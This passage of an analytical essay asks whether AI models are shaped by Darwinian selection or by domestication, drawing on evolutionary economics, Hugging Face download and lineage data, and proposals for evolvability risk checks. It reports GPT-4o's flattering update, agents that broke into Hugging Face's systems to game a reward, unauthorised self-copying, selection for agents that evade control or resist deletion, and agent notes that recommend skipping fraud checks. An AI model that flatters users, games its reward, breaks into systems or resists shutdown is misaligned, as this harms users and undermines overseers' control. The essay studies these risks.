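Boudry and Friederich stress that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. That is a good reason to call the process domestication, but it doesn't rule out selection. Seedless bananas reproduce only because growers replant their shoots, but they still undergo selection. When a fungus killed the Gros Michel variety, growers replaced it with the Cavendish.

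*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* argues that circumstances outside a group of things can give them heritable differences in fitness, which would allow such cases in theory. Its own example is yet another kind of unit, a person together with an AI device. For such pairs to evolve, the person and the device would have to keep adapting to each other in ways that affect their fitness, and parents' devices would have to pass their contents to their children's devices.

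### Copying, keeping and imitating

When a developer fine-tunes published weights, the original model has offspring in a fairly plain sense. A company that keeps one model in service and drops nine others changes the mix of models in use, but no model has reproduced. Buskes would compare this second case to the solar system, where gravity sorted bodies that had no offspring.

*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* disputes that reproduction is necessary. The article defines Darwinian evolution as a change over time in the distribution of variants that results from interactions with their environment that affect their fitness, and uses simulations to show that things that never reproduce can evolve in this sense. Retiring the less successful AI models would count as evolution under this definition. The definition is defensible, but keeping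 the best of ten models can't produce a model better than that one. Further improvement requires somebody to modify the survivor, as companies do when they update a chatbot without changing its name.

Imitation can spread a method without copying the model that introduced it. Suppose a laboratory finds a better way to train models, and four rivals learn it from its publications and apply it to their own weights. Five laboratories now use the method, but the model that introduced it has no new descendants and has probably lost customers. Boudry and Friederich note that companies often release products that recombine features of several earlier ones, including their competitors'. A count of successors built from a model's weights would miss both the imitation and the recombination.

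### Nelson and Winter's evolutionary economics

Boudry and Friederich accept that many markets meet Lewontin's conditions. Products vary, most descend from earlier products, and customers' purchases decide which product lines continue. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter put firms at the centre instead. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), they argued that firms seldom work out the best of all possible actions. Firms mostly follow routines, meaning settled ways of producing, pricing, hiring and doing research, and these routines play a part like that of genes:

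1. Firms whose routines suit present conditions make larger profits.
2. They invest the profits and grow, so a larger share of the industry follows their routines.
3. Firms with disappointing profits search for better routines, either by altering their own or by imitating other firms'.

Growth therefore plays the same role as reproduction in biology. Nelson and Winter openly called their theory Lamarckian, because firms keep what they learn and tend to look for new ways of doing things when they are in trouble.

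An AI company's routines include how it collects data, which tests a model must pass before release and how much weight it gives users' ratings in training. These routines can outlast any particular model. If the company grows, more of the world's AI will come from its routines, even if it retires each model within a year.

Selection among firms and selection among models can also change the same trait in opposite directions. Suppose two companies, North and South, each have half the market. North's model flatters users in 20 per cent of its answers and South's in 40 per cent, so the average is 30. South then grows to 60 per cent of the market because it also sells a popular phone, which raises the average to 32. Over the same period, each company tests several new versions of its model and keeps one that flatters users 5 percentage points less often, which brings the average down to 27.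 Competition between the companies made flattery more common, even though customers were choosing a phone, while the choice of versions within each company made it less common.

Nelson and Winter's second step fits AI imperfectly. A laboratory with patient investors or a rich parent company can grow for years without profits. Its growth then depends on what its backers expect its models to earn, and those expectations may be wrong.

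### A handful of developers

Even a good method can disappear by chance when few laboratories might adopt it. The Moran model, a standard tool of population genetics, shows how much numbers matter. It keeps a population at a fixed size N. At each step one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member. If a new variant is r times as likely to reproduce as each of the others, the chance that it eventually takes over the whole population is:

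$$P=\frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^{N}}$$

Suppose one of five laboratories adopts a method with a 10 per cent advantage, so r is 1.1. The method has a 24 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 20 per cent for a method with no advantage. In a population of 1,000, the chances are about 9 per cent with the advantage and 0.1 per cent without it. The advantage therefore multiplies the chance of takeover by about 90 in the large population, but by only 1.2 in the small one.

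Laboratories choose their methods deliberately, but their decisions may depend on things unrelated to the trait under study. An executive may prefer one research team, or a supplier may deliver chips late. Such reasons tend to cancel out across hundreds of companies, but when there are only five, one such reason can determine what most people use for a year. A historian who knows the people and the contracts will often explain why certain models lead better than a theory of selection can. Models with published weights are a more promising population for the theory because many thousands of people decide which ones to copy.

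### Many breeders or an ecology

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think those thousands of people make AI development look "less like husbandry and more like ecology." In the same passage, which Boudry quotes, they object that the case he makes with Friederich largely assumes central control over copying. Where weights are public, models are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which ones spread.

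Boudry answers that many people with different tastes are still breeders. He notes that people have bred dogs in many directions, and adds that similar variety should make it harder for any one type of AI to take over, including one that seeks dominance.

That holds only where people's choices differ. Early farmers may have disagreed about the taste or colour of wheat, but when they harvested it with sickles, they all tended to lose the grain that fell to the ground and carry home the grain that stayed on the stalk. They sowed part of what they carried home, so over many generations wheat lost the ability to scatter its own seed, though nobody needed to intend that. Independent breeders can therefore converge on a trait that none of them was aiming for. Boudry and Friederich accept the general point that market competition can lead to outcomes no participant intended.

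Müller and colleagues also argue that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. A firm may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may select for engagement or the ability to get past filters. Attackers may select for skill at attacking, and markets may reward an early release over a safe one. This later selection could bring back traits the firm had removed.

Boudry grants this, but describes the results as the work of people breeding AI for their own ends. He compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He is right that fine-tuning a model to write scams is not blind selection. But his answer makes the word "domesticated" much less reassuring. A developer that publishes weights loses control over their reproduction, and the people who gain control may want the opposite of what the developer wanted.

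Both sides could accept that the farmers controlled which wheat reproduced but did not steer how it changed. Noticing the unintended trait in time to select against it matters more than whether the process is called breeding or ecology.

### What people download

Hugging Face, whose records Laufer and colleagues used to build family trees of models, also counts downloads, with at most one per user, per model, per day. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues analysed the weekly counts from June 2020 to August 2025. They removed models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million models and 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

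Downloads were spread very unequally among models. The researchers listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Only 2,875 different models filled those 53,000 places, so each spent about 18 weeks on the list on average. Together they made up 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Most models attract interest for a much shorter time. Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release, and that the average period of engagement is about six weeks.

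The leaders also changed. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Their share then fell as that of independent developers rose. Downloads began to concentrate again in 2025 with the success of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

Raw download counts can mislead, because software downloads models too. The tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically fetch a small model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses, so it looks very fit by this measure. In their main analysis, Longpre and colleagues reduce this effect by counting only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

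The researchers also had to decide whom to credit when someone downloads an altered copy of a model. Many people use models that an intermediary has compressed to run on an ordinary computer. If downloads are credited to the account that hosts the copy, one such intermediary, lmstudio-community, received 16.4 per cent of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6 per cent for Qwen's. For some analyses, the researchers instead traced each altered copy back to its original and credited the original's developer. In evolutionary terms, this measures the success of the ancestor rather than the offspring.

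Counting descendants gives yet another result. By March 2026, according to Hugging Face, developers had made more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models, and Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined. A model family with a modest share of direct downloads can therefore have very many descendants. Derivatives are the better measure for a theory about inherited weights, though many of them may have no descendants of their own.

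It is harder to tell which traits users are selecting. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but a minority of very large models pulled up that average, and the median grew only from 326 to 406 million. Small models receive far more downloads in total, but much of that lead comes from developers releasing far more of them and not from what users choose. When the ATOM Project, which measures the adoption of open models, used Hugging Face's data to compare only the ten most popular models in each size range, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion weights had about four times as many downloads as the typical one with over 100 billion.

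Longpre and colleagues treat downloads as a rough measure of attention and reuse, not of actual use or revenue. The records show that some models spread far more than others, but they can't separate the effect of the models' traits from the effects of a famous name, a prominent place on the site or a release in a quiet week.

### The GPT-4o case

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a selection decision that went wrong. The company's model GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT in May 2024 and received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI says that for such updates its engineers tested many small training changes separately and combined the promising ones into a candidate. The candidate then went through automatic tests, hands-on trials by expert staff and an A/B test, which gives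 a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

The update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

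The candidate did well in the automatic tests, none of which measured flattery. Users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the time, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback.

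Users did exert selection here, and they favoured a trait that the developer had told its models to avoid. But they did not control the outcome, because a few managers overruled the testers and then, within days, the users. Boudry could fairly call this domestication, since OpenAI decided throughout which version to run. Müller and colleagues could reply that OpenAI, as the breeder, had selected a version it did not want and found out only after releasing it.

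Users can keep a model in service for longer, as they later did with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after strong protests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to adapt their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

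Users resisted GPT-4o's retirement, though VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* writes more dramatically of the model pleasing people in ways that "resisted its own retirement". Their attachment links a trait to survival, because OpenAI gives the model's warmth as one reason for restoring it. The trait also seems to have outlived the model by imitation. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.1 took any weights from GPT-4o, but engineers can train a new model to be warmer without them.

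OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, six months after restoring it, because, it said, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how much people liked the model if the total includes free users, who had not regained access to it. Business customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations moved to newer models by default, so the company picked the replacement rather than leaving the choice to users.

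Programmers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. GPT-4o's supporters were still campaigning in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). One of them proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights without the training data or methods, and compared this to sharing a finished dish but not the recipe. If OpenAI agreed, anyone could build on GPT-4o, and the company could no longer end the lineage.

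So far, OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o. The oldest version in the API was due to close on 23 October. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that the two remaining dated versions of the main text model would close on 14 January 2027, and it recommended GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. Versions that customers have fine-tuned will close on the same day. In biology, offspring usually survive a parent's death, but these fine-tuned versions run on OpenAI's machines and depend on whether it keeps the original model. Some related speech models with GPT-4o in their names will last until 26 February, and OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated machines that keep a retired model running.

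### Selection that no one steers

AI systems can already copy themselves without authorisation, according to Müller and colleagues. To show that blind selection had begun, researchers would need to find copies that differed in lasting ways, passed those differences on, and spread at different rates because of them, without people choosing which ones to copy.

Rana and Singh propose checks that cover most of this, and they would also ask whether a system has access to outside resources such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, merged models and reward models. Such records are becoming more necessary because inheritance through data is getting harder to trace. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, the share of downloads going to models that disclosed available training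 data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

Rana and Singh count market performance as a selection pressure, so a system could pass all their checks and still be under human direction. A stronger test is whether a trait keeps spreading after the people involved start trying to get rid of it. Antibiotic resistance passes this test. Doctors' prescriptions select for it, and it keeps spreading even though doctors want less of it.

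For AI, the equivalent would be a population of agents that operators were trying to delete, in which those harder to delete became more common. Investigators would have to rule out a programmer secretly releasing better versions, since that would produce the same trend by design. Lineage records could show whether the later agents descended from the survivors. Investigators would also want to see the trend in several separate populations, because in a single small one it could be luck.

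## What a Darwinian account still explains

A Darwinian account could still be worth having even if the critics are right that developers design the variants, successors inherit what earlier models learned, and people do nearly all the selecting. To do more than rename what we already know, it would have to predict something that engineers and economists wouldn't expect, or connect facts that otherwise look unrelated.

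### Traits nobody chose

Breeders who select for one trait often get others too. The best-known example is the Russian fox experiment, to which Soubki and colleagues compared their results. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms to test whether selection for tameness alone would produce the other traits Darwin had noticed in domestic animals. The experimenters put a hand into each fox's cage and bred from the foxes that showed the least fear. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females became parents in each generation, and the researchers sometimes brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding. They compared the results with an unselected population.

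Within about ten generations, the selected foxes craved human attention. In the popular account they also developed floppy ears, curled tails and piebald coats. The published frequencies, which Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) collected in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, are less dramatic:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
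| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Foxes there were already unusually friendly, a few had floppy ears as adults, and the breeders had deliberately selected for white markings. So white patches existed before Belyaev began selecting for tameness. If the traits were linked, the tamest foxes in the selected population should be the most likely to have patches or curled tails, but Lord and colleagues found no data showing this. Both populations were also so small that chance alone could have produced large differences between them.

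Other biologists defended the idea that domestic animals share a set of linked traits. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to the critics, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their criteria too restrictive. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* recounts the archaeologist Melinda Zeder's argument that finding such traits in the founding foxes can't refute the syndrome. She is right, but friendly foxes with white patches aren't evidence for it either if breeders chose the patches. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the only trait domestic animals clearly share is tameness, which is part of the definition of a domestic animal.

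To tell a real link from chance, researchers would need several selected populations and several unselected ones. AI researchers can run such comparisons easily, as Soubki and colleagues did with hints and Pilgrim and colleagues did with simulated markets. AI therefore offers better-measured examples of traits that nobody chose than the foxes do.

The rival explanation is that people optimised a poor proxy, a measure that only partly tracks what they want. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, connect this explanation to older work on organisations. In 1975 Steven Kerr described how employers reward one behaviour while hoping for another. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong incentives for one measurable activity can draw effort away from others. Lo and Zhao's result about an evaluator with the wrong target expresses the same worry mathematically.

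Pilgrim and colleagues' token market charged agents for length and ignored mistakes, so it fits Kerr's account of reward systems that encourage the wrong behavior. It fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory less well, because their workers respond to incentives, whereas the agents in the market never learned the rules. Selection explains how the population could change anyway. Still, a manager would mostly need to know that the market measured cost but not accuracy.

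A poor proxy can't explain a trait that comes along when the measure is exactly right. Belyaev wanted tame foxes and got them. If white patches did come with tameness, the fault was not in his test. Something similar could happen when developers train ten versions of a model and keep the one that codes best. The best of ten is about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. If coding skill and flattery both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ across versions, the chosen version's flattery should differ from the average by

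$$\text{shift}=1.54\,\rho\,\sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation of flattery. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, flattery rises by about 3 points, even if the coding test is perfect. Developers could estimate the correlation from one batch of versions and predict the side effect in the next.

That prediction has a size and a direction, and the poor-proxy explanation provides neither. But making the prediction requires only statistics and the fact that developers keep the best version, so a statistician who thought to ask the question could do it without Darwinian theory. The prediction also applies only to differences between versions. Brennan and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to exploit coding tests then misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. If every version changes in that way, the explanation is how training affects a network,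 and calling the result "hitchhiking" between versions doesn't help explain it.

### Reconstructing descent

More than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documentation, and fewer than 30 per cent name a parent model, according to Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. Their Model Atlas is a map of which models came from which. Where uploaders have left out the parent, the researchers infer it:

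1. They measure how far apart the models' weights are. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so relatives have similar numbers. A sample of 100 neurons per model is usually enough.
2. They sort the models by date. In 99.73 per cent of over 400,000 documented relationships, the parent appeared on the site before the child.
3. They rule out compressed copies as parents, because 99.41 per cent of these have no descendants.
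4. They separate two patterns that weights alone confuse. Successive snapshots of one training run form a chain, in which models close in time are also close in weights. Siblings trained from one parent with different settings form a fan, in which this need not hold.

The method identified 79 per cent of the links in a family of Qwen models, 80 per cent in a Llama family and 85 per cent in a family of image generators. The researchers' earlier method, from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), identified 33, 19 and 51 per cent. Before the test, Horwitz and colleagues kept at most three childless models per parent, so accuracy on the whole site may differ. Much of the method's success depends on knowing how developers behave. Without the rule about compressed copies, accuracy on the Llama family fell to 37 per cent.

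That method needs the models' weights. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, use only what models write, so they can also study models whose weights are private. They treat a prompt as a gene and its possible continuations as alleles, the variants of a gene. They give each model 128 unfinished passages of mathematics or code, 32 times each, and compare the first four characters of the replies. The similarity of two models is a standard measure from population genetics:

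$$S=\frac{\sum P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum P_1(a|g)^2\;\sum P_2(a|g)^2}}$$

Here P₁(a|g) is how often the first model continues prompt g with a, P₂(a|g) is how often the second model does, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. If one model continues a single prompt with "sum" 80 per cent of the time and "total" 20 per cent, and another uses them 60 and 40 per cent of the time, their similarity is 0.94. Two models that never give the same continuation score 0.

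Yax and colleagues compared 111 open and 45 closed models, which mostly grouped into their known families. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the method recovered the true tree exactly from the mathematics prompts. With the code prompts, it got the branching right but misplaced the root. The similarities also predicted about half of the variation in benchmark scores, including for model families not used to fit the prediction.

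However, models can resemble each other without being related by descent. The OPT and Pythia models appear near each other although they are separate families, probably because both were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Biologists' tree-drawing methods also assume that common ancestors are extinct, whereas Mistral 7B is still available alongside its descendants, so these methods show it as their cousin. But Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 parent models had disappeared from the site, including a version of Stable Diffusion that was still listed as a source for 3,038 other models.

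These methods produce new claims that people can check, such as which undisclosed model a company started from. But neither method assumes that any model outcompeted another. Scholars of medieval manuscripts work out who copied from whom by comparing scribes' mistakes, without assuming that better manuscripts outcompeted worse ones. Good engineering records would give the same family tree with fewer errors. The methods' success is evidence for descent with modification, which nobody in the dispute denies, but it isn't evidence for or against selection. Similarly, manlius, a newsletter writer on complex systems, argues that we can't identify the cause of a pattern in the Atlas's network from the pattern alone.

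Selectionists still need the family trees to count each model's successors. If a method assigns a fifth of the successors to the wrong parents, the count for any one model may be badly off. Current methods also can't yet recover some relationships between models, including distillation, according to Horwitz and colleagues.

### Whether rule-following and helpfulness last

The two companion papers to Lo and Zhao's comparison of learning and selection make predictions that do depend on selection. Brennan and colleagues use the same two-action population, but now one action is to complete a task and the other is to obey a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant asked for a confidential document can send it or withhold it. As before, the same action succeeds for every copy in a generation, and copies that chose the other one leave no successors.

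Suppose people reward the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in the other 20. The fastest-growing lineage again matches these odds, so 80 per cent of its copies complete the task and 20 per cent obey the rule. Each copy then earns a reward 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a copy that always completes the task. But a lineage made up only of copies that always complete the task would last five generations on average.

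Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of building an agent. The first agent pursues only the task, so it does well in tests that score only the task but fails once conduct matters. The second gives fixed weights to the task and a rule of conduct, so it will break the rule if the task becomes valuable enough, even where people never reward breaking it. The third learns from experience how often people reward each action, and eventually divides its choices between the actions in the best proportion.

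What the third agent learns can also wear off. Suppose it starts with one imaginary observation of each kind and then sees the rule rewarded 100 times. It will break the rule about 1 per cent of the time. After ten rounds of training that reward only the task, it will break the rule about 10 per cent of the time, and after 100 rounds, half the time. An agent that had seen the rule rewarded 1,000 times would need about 1,000 such rounds before it broke the rule half the time. An agent that forgets older lessons would reach that rate sooner. A built-in prohibition can't wear off, but experience can't correct it if it is mistaken.

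Engineers already knew that new training can undo old training. The prediction that resistance grows in proportion to earlier experience is new, and researchers could test it on language models. Brennan and colleagues have so far used small neural networks, and they don't claim that the same mechanism governs commercial models. The prediction also concerns learning, and it would hold for a single agent with no competitors.

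Selection does produce the 80–20 split, but only if all copies share the same outcome. If the reward is common to all copies only half the time, the best share for the task rises to 88 per cent, and if each copy faces its own judge, always completing the task is best. Real customers mostly judge their own copies. Companies can also repair a lineage instead of ending it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o's flattering update. The mathematics is the same as for a gambler dividing a stake between horses, which J. L. Kelly worked out in 1956, but selection could lead a population to the same division without anyone choosing it.

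Brennan and colleagues also apply the model to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They were judged only on whether they captured a piece of text from a target program, and the intended route was closed for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. Unless somebody had kept and copied the successful agents, the incident is an example of a badly designed reward rather than of selection.

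Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would preserve behaviour that benefits people. In their model, an AI instance either spends a fraction c of its resources helping people or spends everything on copying itself. In each generation, there is a probability p that a failure hits every instance in a lineage at once, perhaps because they share weights or a data centre. People then restore helpful instances with probability s and selfish ones with probability 1 − s.

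If people restore both kinds equally often, selection never favours helping. Helpful AI may make humanity richer and better able to support AI, but the selfish lineages benefit just as much. If people also reward helpful instances in normal times by enough to cover the cost, selection favours helping all the time. When people offer only restoration, the share of instances that help settles at

$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\,\frac{(1-s)+h}{2s-1}$$

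where h is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's capacity to restore it. A negative result means that none help. The table assumes that a shared failure happens in 2 per cent of generations and that helping costs 5 per cent of an instance's resources.

| How accurately people pick out helpful instances (s) | Self-restoration (h) | Share that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
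| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 3% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |

Small losses of accuracy and small gains in independence therefore add up quickly. Lo and Zhao also find that people may stop checking which systems are helpful and which are selfish, because they benefit when others check. If people judge systems imperfectly, heavy penalties can favour those that only look helpful or that evade control. Helpfulness that depends on restrictions fades once the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding it. Selection may preserve some helpfulness but too little for humans to survive.

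An economist would recognise much of this as insurance and free riding, but the thresholds are new. With these numbers and no self-restoration, helping disappears once people's accuracy falls below about 78 per cent. Researchers could look for such a threshold in a simulated market like Pilgrim and colleagues' by adding failures that hit whole lineages. Applying the formula to real companies is much harder because it requires measuring how often lineages fail together and how much they lose by helping. Companies currently sell helpfulness, so being useful to customers usually brings an AI system resources. The mathematical model is therefore most relevant to a future in which AI systems can prosper without pleasing anyone.

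### A check for evolvability

Rana and Singh want regulators to act before that point. In their July 2026 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks. It would cover the whole system around a model, because that system can change while the weights stay the same. They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run.

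They would permit the release of high-impact agents only under a set of rules. Agents could not acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. The agents would run in isolated environments, and each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. An independent party would log risky actions, and developers would test whether the agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

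Most of these rules are sensible security, and an engineer who had never heard of Lewontin might write the same list. The questions about inheritance and selection are more distinctive. For example, a company might run a thousand customer-service agents on one model. Each agent keeps notes, and a scheduling program copies the notes of the agents that close the most cases. A few of those notes recommend skipping a fraud check. The model has not changed since it passed its safety tests, so repeating those tests without the notes would not reveal the problem. Monitoring might catch it once fraud had risen. An evolvability assessment would show that the notes last and differ, and that the program copies some more than others, so it could warn of the risk before the habit spread.

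The proposal would also raise many false alarms, because plenty of harmless coding assistants keep memories, write their own tools and compete for customers. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but they list mostly prohibitions and safeguards. They give no figure for how faithfully a system must inherit changes, or how unequally its variants must spread, before regulators should worry. As it stands, the proposal mainly organises known risks, though it also draws attention to combinations that a test of the model alone would miss.

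The company could also test the selectionist explanation of the skipped fraud checks by having the scheduler pick notes at random. If the habit is spreading because the scheduler favours certain notes, it should then stop spreading. If each agent is working out for itself that skipping the check closes cases faster, the habit will keep spreading.
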